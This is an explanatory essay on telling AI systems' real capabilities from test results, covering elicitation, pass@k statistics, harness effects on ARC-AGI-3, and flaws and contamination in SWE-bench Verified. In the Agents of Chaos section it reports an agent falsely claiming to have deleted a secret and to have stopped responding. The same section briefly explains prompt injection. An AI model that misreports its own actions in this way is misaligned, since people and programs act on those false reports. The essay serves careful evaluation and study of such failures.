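# How to tell what AI systems can do now from what they cannot yet learn to do

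## What it means that an AI system can or cannot do something

People draw large conclusions from the tests that artificial intelligence (AI) systems pass and fail. A developer may announce that a new model can write working software, while a critic answers that it only recombines what it has read and will never reason, and a regulator has to decide whom to believe. These claims are about capability, which is what a system would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if its behaviour aimed at the task. Performance is what the system actually did in a given test, and it may understate or overstate the capability.

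Most of the debate today is about large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and the software agents that companies build on them. Opinion about these systems is unusually split. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that one researcher considers a system intelligent while another considers the same system a pattern matcher, and that the field has no agreed way to decide who is right.

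### One wrong answer, six explanations

Suppose a tester asks a language model for the product of 7,346 and 8,219, and the grading program marks the reply wrong. This could happen for six kinds of reasons.

1. The test is faulty. The grader expected 60376774, say, and rejected 60,376,774 because of the commas.
2. The tester did not get the best out of the model. Perhaps the instructions demanded a bare number at once, with no written working and no calculator. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's best performance elicitation.
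3. The training lacked something, such as enough worked examples of long multiplication.
4. The model is too small, and a larger one with the same design and the same training data would have got it right.
5. The architecture (the fixed design of the network) or the method of training stands in the way, so that no model of this kind would ever multiply long numbers reliably.
6. No system could do it. A pocket calculator disposes of this explanation for multiplication, but it does hold for other tasks. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

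Models have actually failed at this sort of sum. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models got worse at arithmetic as the numbers grew, and had particular trouble with the middle digits of products. They also did worse at the last digit of a product than at the first, even though the last digit takes one small multiplication (6 × 9 is 54, so the answer above ends in 4). The survey lists reliance on rules of thumb and limited numerical precision as causes, and its remedies include step-by-step training examples and writing the digits in reverse order. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin) describes a case of faulty grading, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding test between updates, though only the layout of its code had changed.

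The six explanations are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Reading the answer key takes minutes. Retraining a model takes a budget that most testers do not have, and showing that an architecture rules something out takes a proof or a long record of failed attempts. A single test result cannot show whether a failure is a fixable gap or a structural limit. It is a fixable gap if it disappears when somebody changes the test, the prompt, the tools, the amount of computation, the training data or the size of the model, while keeping the same basic design. It is a structural limit if it persists through all those changes because of the architecture or the method of training.

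### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by numerical weights. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, most of the probability should fall on "be". To write a text, the surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

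Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. It represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, using an operation called attention. Attention updates each token with information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Because the number of layers is fixed, a standard transformer can do only a limited number of computing steps in a row before it must produce a token. This makes tasks like long multiplication difficult, since each carry depends on the one before.

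Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over text and code, which may total trillions of words, and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

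Developers have also trained recent models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare this to giving a student pen and paper. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next step, so a longer chain lets the model perform more sequential steps of computation.

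The last layer is the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents set up on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each was given a virtual machine, a command line, access to the chat service Discord, and memory files that it could edit. The agents also had email accounts. Every thirty minutes, a "heartbeat" was supposed to prompt each agent to work through a checklist. The same model in a plain chat window has none of this, so the claim that it "can manage an inbox" may be true only when it has the scaffold.

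### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance standard in 1965. Competence was a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance was what the speaker actually said, including slips and half-finished sentences. The distinction applies well beyond language. A student can do well on an exam by cheating, without competence, or know the material and still do badly because of panic. Engineers who speak of a model's capability mostly mean what Chomsky meant by competence.

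Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines, with image recognition as the main case, and called for "species-fair" comparisons. In such a comparison, researchers check whether the person and the machine worked under the same constraints before concluding that the machine lacks something the person has. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarizes the method as putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on the human, and adapting the task to whichever is being tested.

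The distinction between competence and performance can be abused to dismiss every failure of a system as a mere performance error. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a task's standard "under fair testing conditions", and they count conditions as fair when nothing extraneous interferes. A defender of the system could misread this to mean that any conditions in which it fails are unfair. Anyone who blames an outside factor should therefore remove it and show that the same system then succeeds. Until they do, both their explanation and the claim that the system lacks the competence are hypotheses.

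### What a model would do if it "tried"

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin believe most practitioners count a model as able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions (the prompt, the way of sampling tokens and so on) in which it reliably succeeds. They argue that one success is not enough, since a program that prints random tokens will sometimes print a right answer, and that one failure does not show inability, since a different prompt might have worked.

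They think this is still too generous, because a success can be coincidental. In their example, a man called Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen all these vases before, with their labels, or he may be sorting battered vases from well-kept ones, and the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. In either case, he can't detect forgeries in general. The first case is like contamination in a language model, where the training data contains test questions or answers.

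Their solution draws on a philosophical tradition, going back at least to G. E. Moore, which holds that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed across the questions when the best explanation of those outputs is that they are directed at the task.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying", a term that here implies no will or inner effort. The model's output should change when the question changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when the question changes in a way that does not. If a model is adding when it answers 57 to 23 + 34, it should give a different answer to 24 + 34 and the same answer to "the sum of 23 and 34". If an instruction before the question makes it answer 57 no matter what, its answer to 23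 + 34 is still correct, but it also answers 57 to 24 + 34, so it was not trying to add. A model that tries to add but gets the sum wrong can still pass the test, and failures of this kind are the ones that count as evidence that it lacks the capability.

An evaluator can therefore put many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test, and measure the success rate among the rest. If that rate is reliably high under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

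The conditional analysis explains the effects of safety training well. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for hate speech, but a clever prompt can often still get them to produce it. On this analysis, the training has changed how often the model "tries" to produce hate speech, but mostly not what happens when it tries.

Harding and Sharadin admit several difficulties. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second part of the test has almost no cases to apply to. Behaviour also cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs for every input, as a real grasp of meaning and a perfect sensitivity to word statistics might. A third difficulty arises if safety training works so well that no prompt can draw hate speech from the model. Most people would say the model can no longer produce it, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be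 true. An amendment from the literature on human abilities deals with this case by requiring that the model have a real probability of taking some action that would bring about the result.

Discarding outputs that don't count as attempts can inflate a model's success rate. If a model usually adds correctly but slips at random, rewording a question it got wrong will usually produce a different answer, so the procedure treats the error as a non-attempt and discards it. The procedure keeps most correct answers, so the success rate among the remaining outputs overstates how reliably the model adds. Harding and Sharadin do warn that the evidence gets weaker as testers discard more outputs, and a tester who uses their procedure should publish the number discarded next to the score.

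A model can do a task if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so saying that it cannot means that it would fail under every set. Nobody tests every set, so a claim of inability is in practice a report on a search, and its reliability depends on how thorough that search was.

### Underrating and overrating

Psychologists who study people are cautious about inferring competence from success and about inferring a lack of competence from failure. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models have learned to distrust success, but many still assume that a model that fails lacks the competence. Millière and Rathkopf attribute this to two anthropocentric biases, which are habits of judging models by human standards without justification.

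Auxiliary oversight is Millière and Rathkopf's term for overlooking a cause of failure that lies outside the ability being tested. The test may include an extra task. Asking a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", tests whether it can pass explicit judgment on grammar. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences tests its sensitivity to grammar more directly, and models often do better that way. The model may also have had too little computation to work with. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who tries to put glow sticks in mason jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more repetitions, with nothing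 else about the model changed, it favoured "glow sticks".

A failure can also start inside the network. Small transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) can learn a general method and still give wrong answers for a while, because memorised answers interfere with it. This kind of failure is harder to excuse, since a user who gets a wrong answer has no reason to care that the network had also learned a sound method. The method does matter to a developer deciding whether to keep training.

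The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model has no real competence if it matches human performance by different means. A model that adds by a procedure no schoolchild uses can still add, provided the procedure works on numbers that are new to the model. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that because pretraining rewards token prediction, a model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. This argument mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute came close to this mistake in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, where he called the reasoning of these models "still just next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". Nanni may be right that the reasoning is poor, but the training objective alone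 does not show it. An unfamiliar method is still a good reason to test further, since it may fail where the human method works.

The opposite bias is anthropomorphism, reading human ability into fluent output, and it is at least as easy to fall into. Buckner (2021), in *Black boxes or unflattering mirrors?*, points out that students of animal behaviour worked hard to guard against anthropomorphism before they recognised the opposite danger. The mistake is easier to make with language models than with any animal. A person who can explain long multiplication clearly can nearly always do it, so a good explanation from a person is decent evidence of the skill. A model has learned from an enormous number of explanations by people who had the skill, and may reproduce the explanation without having the skill itself.

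Ash, one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, reported that it had deleted a secret after it reset an email account, but the data could still be recovered. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then replied to the next person who addressed it. These statements were false, even though they were what a competent assistant would write. False reports do more harm when they come from an agent than from a chatbot, because people and other programs act on them.

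The same caution applies to chains of thought, because a clear derivation does not show that the model reached its answer that way. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the logical validity of a written chain can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that models have sometimes done better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains.

Exam results can also lead assessors to anthropomorphize models. A professional exam is informative about a person because people with the skills it tests tend to have others that it leaves out. Models may have some of these skills without the others. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems have failed variations on the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. An assessor who assumes that skills go together in models as they do in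 people will overrate a model that has passed the exam and underrate one that has failed the riddle.

### Fundamental and fixable: two attempts at sorting

Two papers from February 2026 try to separate deep failures from other kinds. Song and colleagues cover reasoning by language models in general and sort its failures into three types. Fundamental failures are usually intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain. Robustness issues occur when a model succeeds at a task but fails after a change that should not matter, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question.

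"Fundamental" can mean deep in cause or wide in effect here, and the survey's own cases show that a limitation can be one without the other. One limitation it counts as fundamental is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Yet the survey also reports that the curse does not affect BERT, an older transformer that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, so the transformer design alone cannot explain the curse. The survey points to training in one direction only, and the remedies it lists are changes to the training data. To the extent that those work, the reversal curse is a fixable gap.

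The survey also labels failures to combine two known facts as fundamental, although its closing discussion lists them among the failures whose root causes are not fully understood. It classes trouble inferring what other people believe as an application-specific limitation, even though it traces this trouble partly to the architecture. The survey seems to sort failures mostly by how broad they are.

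Shapira and colleagues draw on a live experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the six agents. They call a failure contingent if better engineering would probably fix it, and fundamental if fixing it may require rethinking the architecture. Their best example of a fundamental failure is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A transformer receives its owner's orders and a stranger's email as tokens in one stream, so nothing in the input itself marks which of them has authority. This mechanism is better support for their claim than the label "fundamental" alone, because it implies that the weakness will persist in any model that takes both in one stream. It doesn't determine how often attacks will succeed, and training might greatly reduce that rate without bringing it to zero.

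The boundary between an engineering problem and a deeper one is not always clear. Lacking a private workspace is an engineering problem, but an agent that has one and does not recognize that outsiders can see into it may have a deeper problem that remains after the workspace is fixed.

Neither paper gives a test for sorting a failure that nobody has seen before. Both sort failures by judgment after the fact, relying on whatever explanation is current. The closest thing to a test happened by accident in *Agents of Chaos*. The agents rarely used their heartbeats and scheduled tasks to work on their own, and kept asking their owners for instructions. The scheduling software was also full of bugs, which might have explained this. Partway through the study, Shapira and colleagues installed a version that fixed part of the problem, but still saw no self-directed work without explicit instructions.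 This is evidence that the scheduler was not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the prompts, the training or something deeper is at fault. Testing each of those would mean changing it separately and observing the agents again.

### Cannot, given what?

The two papers also apply the word "fundamental" to different systems, so they do not contradict each other on this. Song and colleagues use it for failures of the language model itself, including weak arithmetic. *Agents of Chaos* uses it for failures of a model with tools. An agent of that kind has a command line and can use a calculator for multiplication, so weak arithmetic may hardly matter for it.

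Whether an AI system can do something depends on what is held fixed and what can vary, which claims about limits usually leave unstated. A model may be unable to multiply 7,346 by 8,219 when the prompt demands only the final number, but the same model may manage easily with a different prompt and room to write out the steps. Saying that an architecture cannot multiply is a broader claim, because it covers every size of model and every course of training, including ones that nobody has tried. If any machine is allowed, multiplication is trivial, but Turing's halting problem still cannot be solved.

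What counts as part of the model is partly a convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest including whatever stays the same across all evaluations of the model. They settle on the weights and the architecture, and count the prompt, the sampling method and the scaffold as conditions, though they allow that a sufficiently elaborate scaffold makes a new model. On their view, further training also makes a new model. They also imagine a product with a content filter that catches every harmful output before the user sees it. The product cannot produce such output, although the model inside it still can. A customer needs to know what the product can do, while someone worried about theft of the weights needs to know what the model can do.

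Press coverage tends to lose these distinctions. Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the reasoning survey, told Live Science that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". That claim covers models of different sizes, but leaves room for better training and new designs. In the same article, Nanni said that "we've basically found the limits of transformers", which covers every transformer that anyone could train. A list of tasks that existing models fail gives some support to Song's claim but far less to Nanni's, because the models on the list are a small and ageing sample of possible transformers.

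## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The same week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he suspected there would be "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Both claims may well be right, but neither can be checked as it stands. OpenAI's sentence leaves out which software ran the model and what the 99.9% is a percentage of. Marcus did not say which tasks he meant or how many problems would count as "loads".

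ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of small puzzle games, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as a human baseline. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among only those who finished it. A model can therefore lose points by wasting moves as well as by failing a level, so its score is not the share of games it wins.

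### Eight things to name

A testable claim specifies the model, its scaffold, the tasks, the standard of success, the success rate, the cost, the human comparison and the date. The table shows both claims in this form. The details of the positive claim come from ARC Prize. The details of the negative claim are invented for illustration, and Marcus did not commit to any of them.

| Part | Positive claim: it can master unfamiliar games | Negative claim: it cannot handle open-ended work |
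|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort |
| Scaffold and tools | ARC Prize's adapter for OpenAI's models, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests | A named agent program with a browser, a command line and email |
| Tasks | The "semi-private" games of ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize does not publish | 100 jobs drawn at random from those posted on a freelancing site in August 2026 |
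| Standard of success | Finishing each level within the baseline number of actions | The client accepts the work without corrections |
| Success rate | 99.9% of the maximum score | Under 50%, with one attempt per job |
| Cost | $18,817 for the whole test | At most $50 per job |
| Human comparison | The median player who finished the level | Freelancers satisfy the client on at least 80 of the same jobs |
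| Date | September 2026 | September 2026 |

Small differences in these parts can change a score a lot. Zeng and colleagues report that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, so the name "ARC-AGI-3" alone does not identify the tasks. The comparison with humans can also be unequal. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third setup that let the model write and run its own code, and warned that its human players had no such tools, not even a scratch pad.

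The random draw in the negative claim stops a critic from filling the list with jobs already known to defeat the model. The claim must also specify enough jobs to give a clear result. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), which describes an experiment on 100 test items, reports exact counts with 95% confidence intervals, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the model satisfied 60 of the 100 clients, the interval would run from about 50% to 69%, which only just rules out "under 50%". A result of 55 satisfied clients would not rule it out.

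This claim covers only one setup, so a critic who says flatly that the model *cannot* do the work should list every setup they tried and report the best result.

A claim can state all this briefly. Frieder (2026) includes most of it in the abstract of *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, which reports that an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with no internet access, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card for nine hours. Frieder also says that this was the highest-scoring submission, which is useful to know because the best of several entries probably scored well partly by luck.

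### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a score of 100.00% for GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3, dated 17 November 2026. The entry covers two models, Astra and Sol, and does not specify a scaffold. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

ARC Prize, which calls these scaffolds harnesses, described both when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. On the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward through the game only what it chooses to write in its notes. It may work out what a lever does, leave that out of its notes, and have to work it out again. The adapted version, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

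GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. At maximum effort, the adapted run cost $17,332 and the standard run $26,098, so higher spending does not explain the adapter's advantage.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's results page, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% but ranks behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

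OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) was about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two settings were retained reasoning and condensed context. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model, and ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a standard setup with no provider-specific settings. The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* when GPT-6 Astra came out.

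That headline goes too far. Similar features only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and three times either of its standard scores is still far below 99.9%, so the newer model must have contributed a great deal. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The 100% is better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do at its best, and the 70.3% is better evidence of how it performs when it has to rely on its own notes.

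### Once, reliably, or in ordinary use

"The model can do it" may mean that the model has done the task once, does it reliably, or does it for ordinary users. Sometimes one success is enough. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and a proof like that is still valid if a hundred attempts failed before it. But an agent that pays invoices has to get them right every time.

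The usual measure for the first claim is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 10% chance of at least one success in 5 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. An announcement that a model has solved a problem could therefore be about a model that fails on nearly every attempt.

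Testers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count c successes, and estimate pass@k from those. Simply putting c/n in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average. The unbiased estimator, for n at least as large as k, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 126 of them miss the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simple formula would have given 41%.

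On a benchmark, testers should make this estimate for each task and then average the results. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both succeed on half of all attempts, but with five attempts per task, the first still solves 50% of the tasks and the second solves about 97%.

Reliability can be measured as the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. If c of n sampled attempts succeed, the unbiased estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k). A model that is right 90% of the time gets eight independent tasks all right only 43% of the time. To get all eight right 90% of the time, it would have to be right on 98.7% of single tasks.

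These formulas assume independent attempts, but real attempts often share a cause of failure. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, a hundred attempts are hardly better than one. The word "reliability" can also mislead. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses a reliability score that measures consistency, which is highest when a model gets each question either always right or always wrong. A model that failed every question every time would therefore score 100%. GPT-5-mini came top with 90.2%, although its average accuracy was only 68%.

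Results can differ again in ordinary use, because users write vague requests and do not tune the scaffold. Ten days after ARC Prize's 100% result, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that feedback had been mostly negative. Mowshowitz was interpreting other people's comments and did not count successes and failures, so the article cannot give a rate. But it quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceding that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". To measure ordinary use, a tester would need a sample of real requests, with the responses judged by the people who made the requests.

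### What twenty failures show

Suppose a model tries a task 20 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 14%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, and here gives 15%.

The model from the earlier example, which succeeds on 2% of attempts, would fail all 20 attempts about two times in three. But with 100 attempts and some way of recognising a right answer, it would probably solve the task. A tester needs about 300 failures without a success to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 1%.

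The bound applies only to the conditions of the test, including the prompt. If the 20 attempts were at 20 different tasks, the bound is on the average success rate across tasks of that kind, so the model may still be able to do a few of them every time. By the same arithmetic, after 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

### The best of many models and attempts

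A user can make several attempts and switch between models, but a benchmark score for one model on one attempt doesn't account for either option. Fowler and colleagues propose reporting the best result that a set of models could achieve at each level of cost, which they call the Capability Frontier. They ran 21 models ten times each on the questions of 16 benchmarks, covering coding, medicine and other subjects. Then they estimated how well an ideal selector would do if it sent each question to the model most likely to get it right. Varying the weight the selector gives to price produces the whole frontier.

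The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4% accuracy, and ideal selection raised this to 88.8%. On average, it removed 54% of the errors on a benchmark. Selection could instead match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost.

The calculation can mislead, because nobody knows which model is really most likely to be right, and choosing the one that did best in the ten attempts favours lucky models. If 21 models all have exactly a 50% chance of answering some question correctly, the best score after ten attempts each will average about 79%. A selector that chooses by score therefore appears to gain 29 points when the real gain is zero.

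Fowler and colleagues correct for this in two ways. First, they measure how the apparent advantage shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and extrapolate to where it would settle. They admit that this is risky with only ten attempts, since their simulations needed about 50 before the simplest curve fitted well. Second, they use a statistical model that assigns each question a topic and a difficulty, and each AI model an aptitude for each topic, and they infer the success rates from those. The correction changed accuracy only slightly on average, from 89.4% to 88.8%, but by 4.5 points on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The uncorrected costs were about a third too low.

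Zeng and colleagues introduced a little of the same bias when they tested their own scaffold on ARC-AGI-3. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better score. The result was 95.35%, and a fresh run without the reruns would probably score lower. But luck can't explain most of the rise from 13.33%.

The 82% in the subtitle of Fowler and colleagues' paper, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, comes from a more generous calculation. Every model gets ten attempts at each question, and a perfect, free judge picks out a right answer if there is one. Accuracy rises to 95.2%, and the 82% is the average share of errors removed. The average cost per question also rises, from about $0.17 to $9.34, although the abstract describes the comparison as being at matched cost.

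The perfect judge matters even more than the money. In programming, running the code against tests comes fairly close to one. But GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, normally offers four possible answers to each question, so somebody guessing at random would include the right one within ten tries 94% of the time. Fowler and colleagues' 100% on that benchmark, from 210 attempts per question, is therefore almost no evidence about the models' knowledge of science. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* handles this better. It reports the share of questions on which any sample was right, but only as a ceiling. Alongside, it gives the result of a selector chosen in advance, which takes the most common of four sampled answers without using the answer key.

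## Checking that a success shows the ability

A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It may have seen the answers in training, found a shortcut that works only on problems like the ones tested, or exploited a weakness in the grading. The company announcing the result may have shown only the model's best attempts. Even a fairly earned score may reflect a much narrower ability than the benchmark's name suggests. There is a separate check for each of these problems, and several of the problems have affected the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

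### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where somebody reported a problem and a programmer changed the code to fix it. The model gets the report and the code from before the change, and has to write its own fix. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees. Some failed on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass.

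Many of these tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped quoting its scores.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts each. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the task had not specified. For example, one task was to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features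 missing from the description. For one task, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 had trouble with. But even if all the other tasks were sound, 82 flawed tasks out of 500 is 16%, so a model that failed all of those could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, had earlier put the error rate at only 5–10%.

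Bad tests like these mostly make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found contamination, which makes them look better. It became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

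OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed them in the most serious cases. All three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) had memorized some of the fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the human fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's ID. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, or how many points this added to its score.

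The two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the arbitrary name that the hidden tests require. A gain of a few points near the top of the scale, where many of the unsolved tasks are flawed, may therefore come from memory rather than skill. This is much less of a problem for the large gains of the benchmark's first year or so, which OpenAI still considers a strong sign of progress. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", a rating from the programme of benchmark reviews that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

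OpenAI had recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had found 249. Even the lower count leaves only 531 sound tasks, and a score of 80.3% means passing 587, so the top model must have passed at least 56 tasks that the audit considered broken. Some of those were probably too easy, because the faults included tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

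*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboard operators would publish audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Once an audit has identified the bad tasks, computing the second score only requires leaving them out and counting again. The second score would not remove the effect of memory, because a model can remember the fix for a fair task.

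### Fresh and private tasks

The best check for contamination is to use tasks the model cannot have seen, either because they were written after its training or have stayed private. Ideally, the tester gives the model old and new tasks of equal difficulty. If it solves 80% of the old ones and 60% of the new ones, memory probably accounts for much of the difference.

Matching the difficulty of two benchmarks is hard. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from private code that the firm licensed from other companies. The best result in September was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. That is less than half the top score on SWE-Bench Pro, but the Real-SWE tasks may be harder, since they involve things like billing and tax calculations, often spread over several connected services. There are also only ten tasks, so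 replacing one that the model always fails with one that it always solves would add ten points to its score.

Another drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't inspect them. OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, even though anyone could read its tasks. A private benchmark could have just as many flaws, and outsiders would have to take its owner's word that it didn't.

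People who publish a benchmark's tasks can put them behind a password. They can also add a canary string, a unique line of text that lets AI developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. This works only if the developers do so, and it misses copies of the same material that lack the string. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified, for example, were already public in the projects themselves.

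### Good directions from a bad map

A model that has never seen the test questions may still be using a method that works only on questions of that kind. Kevin, who sorted the Ming vases by how battered they were, would also do well on new vases if the forgeries were still the battered ones. To catch this, a tester changes the problem so that the shortcut fails but anyone with the real ability should still succeed.

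Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and the direction to take at each intersection, such as north or southwest. The training data included no map. After training, the models could give directions for new trips, and nearly all of their routes were valid, so they seemed to have learned the street plan.

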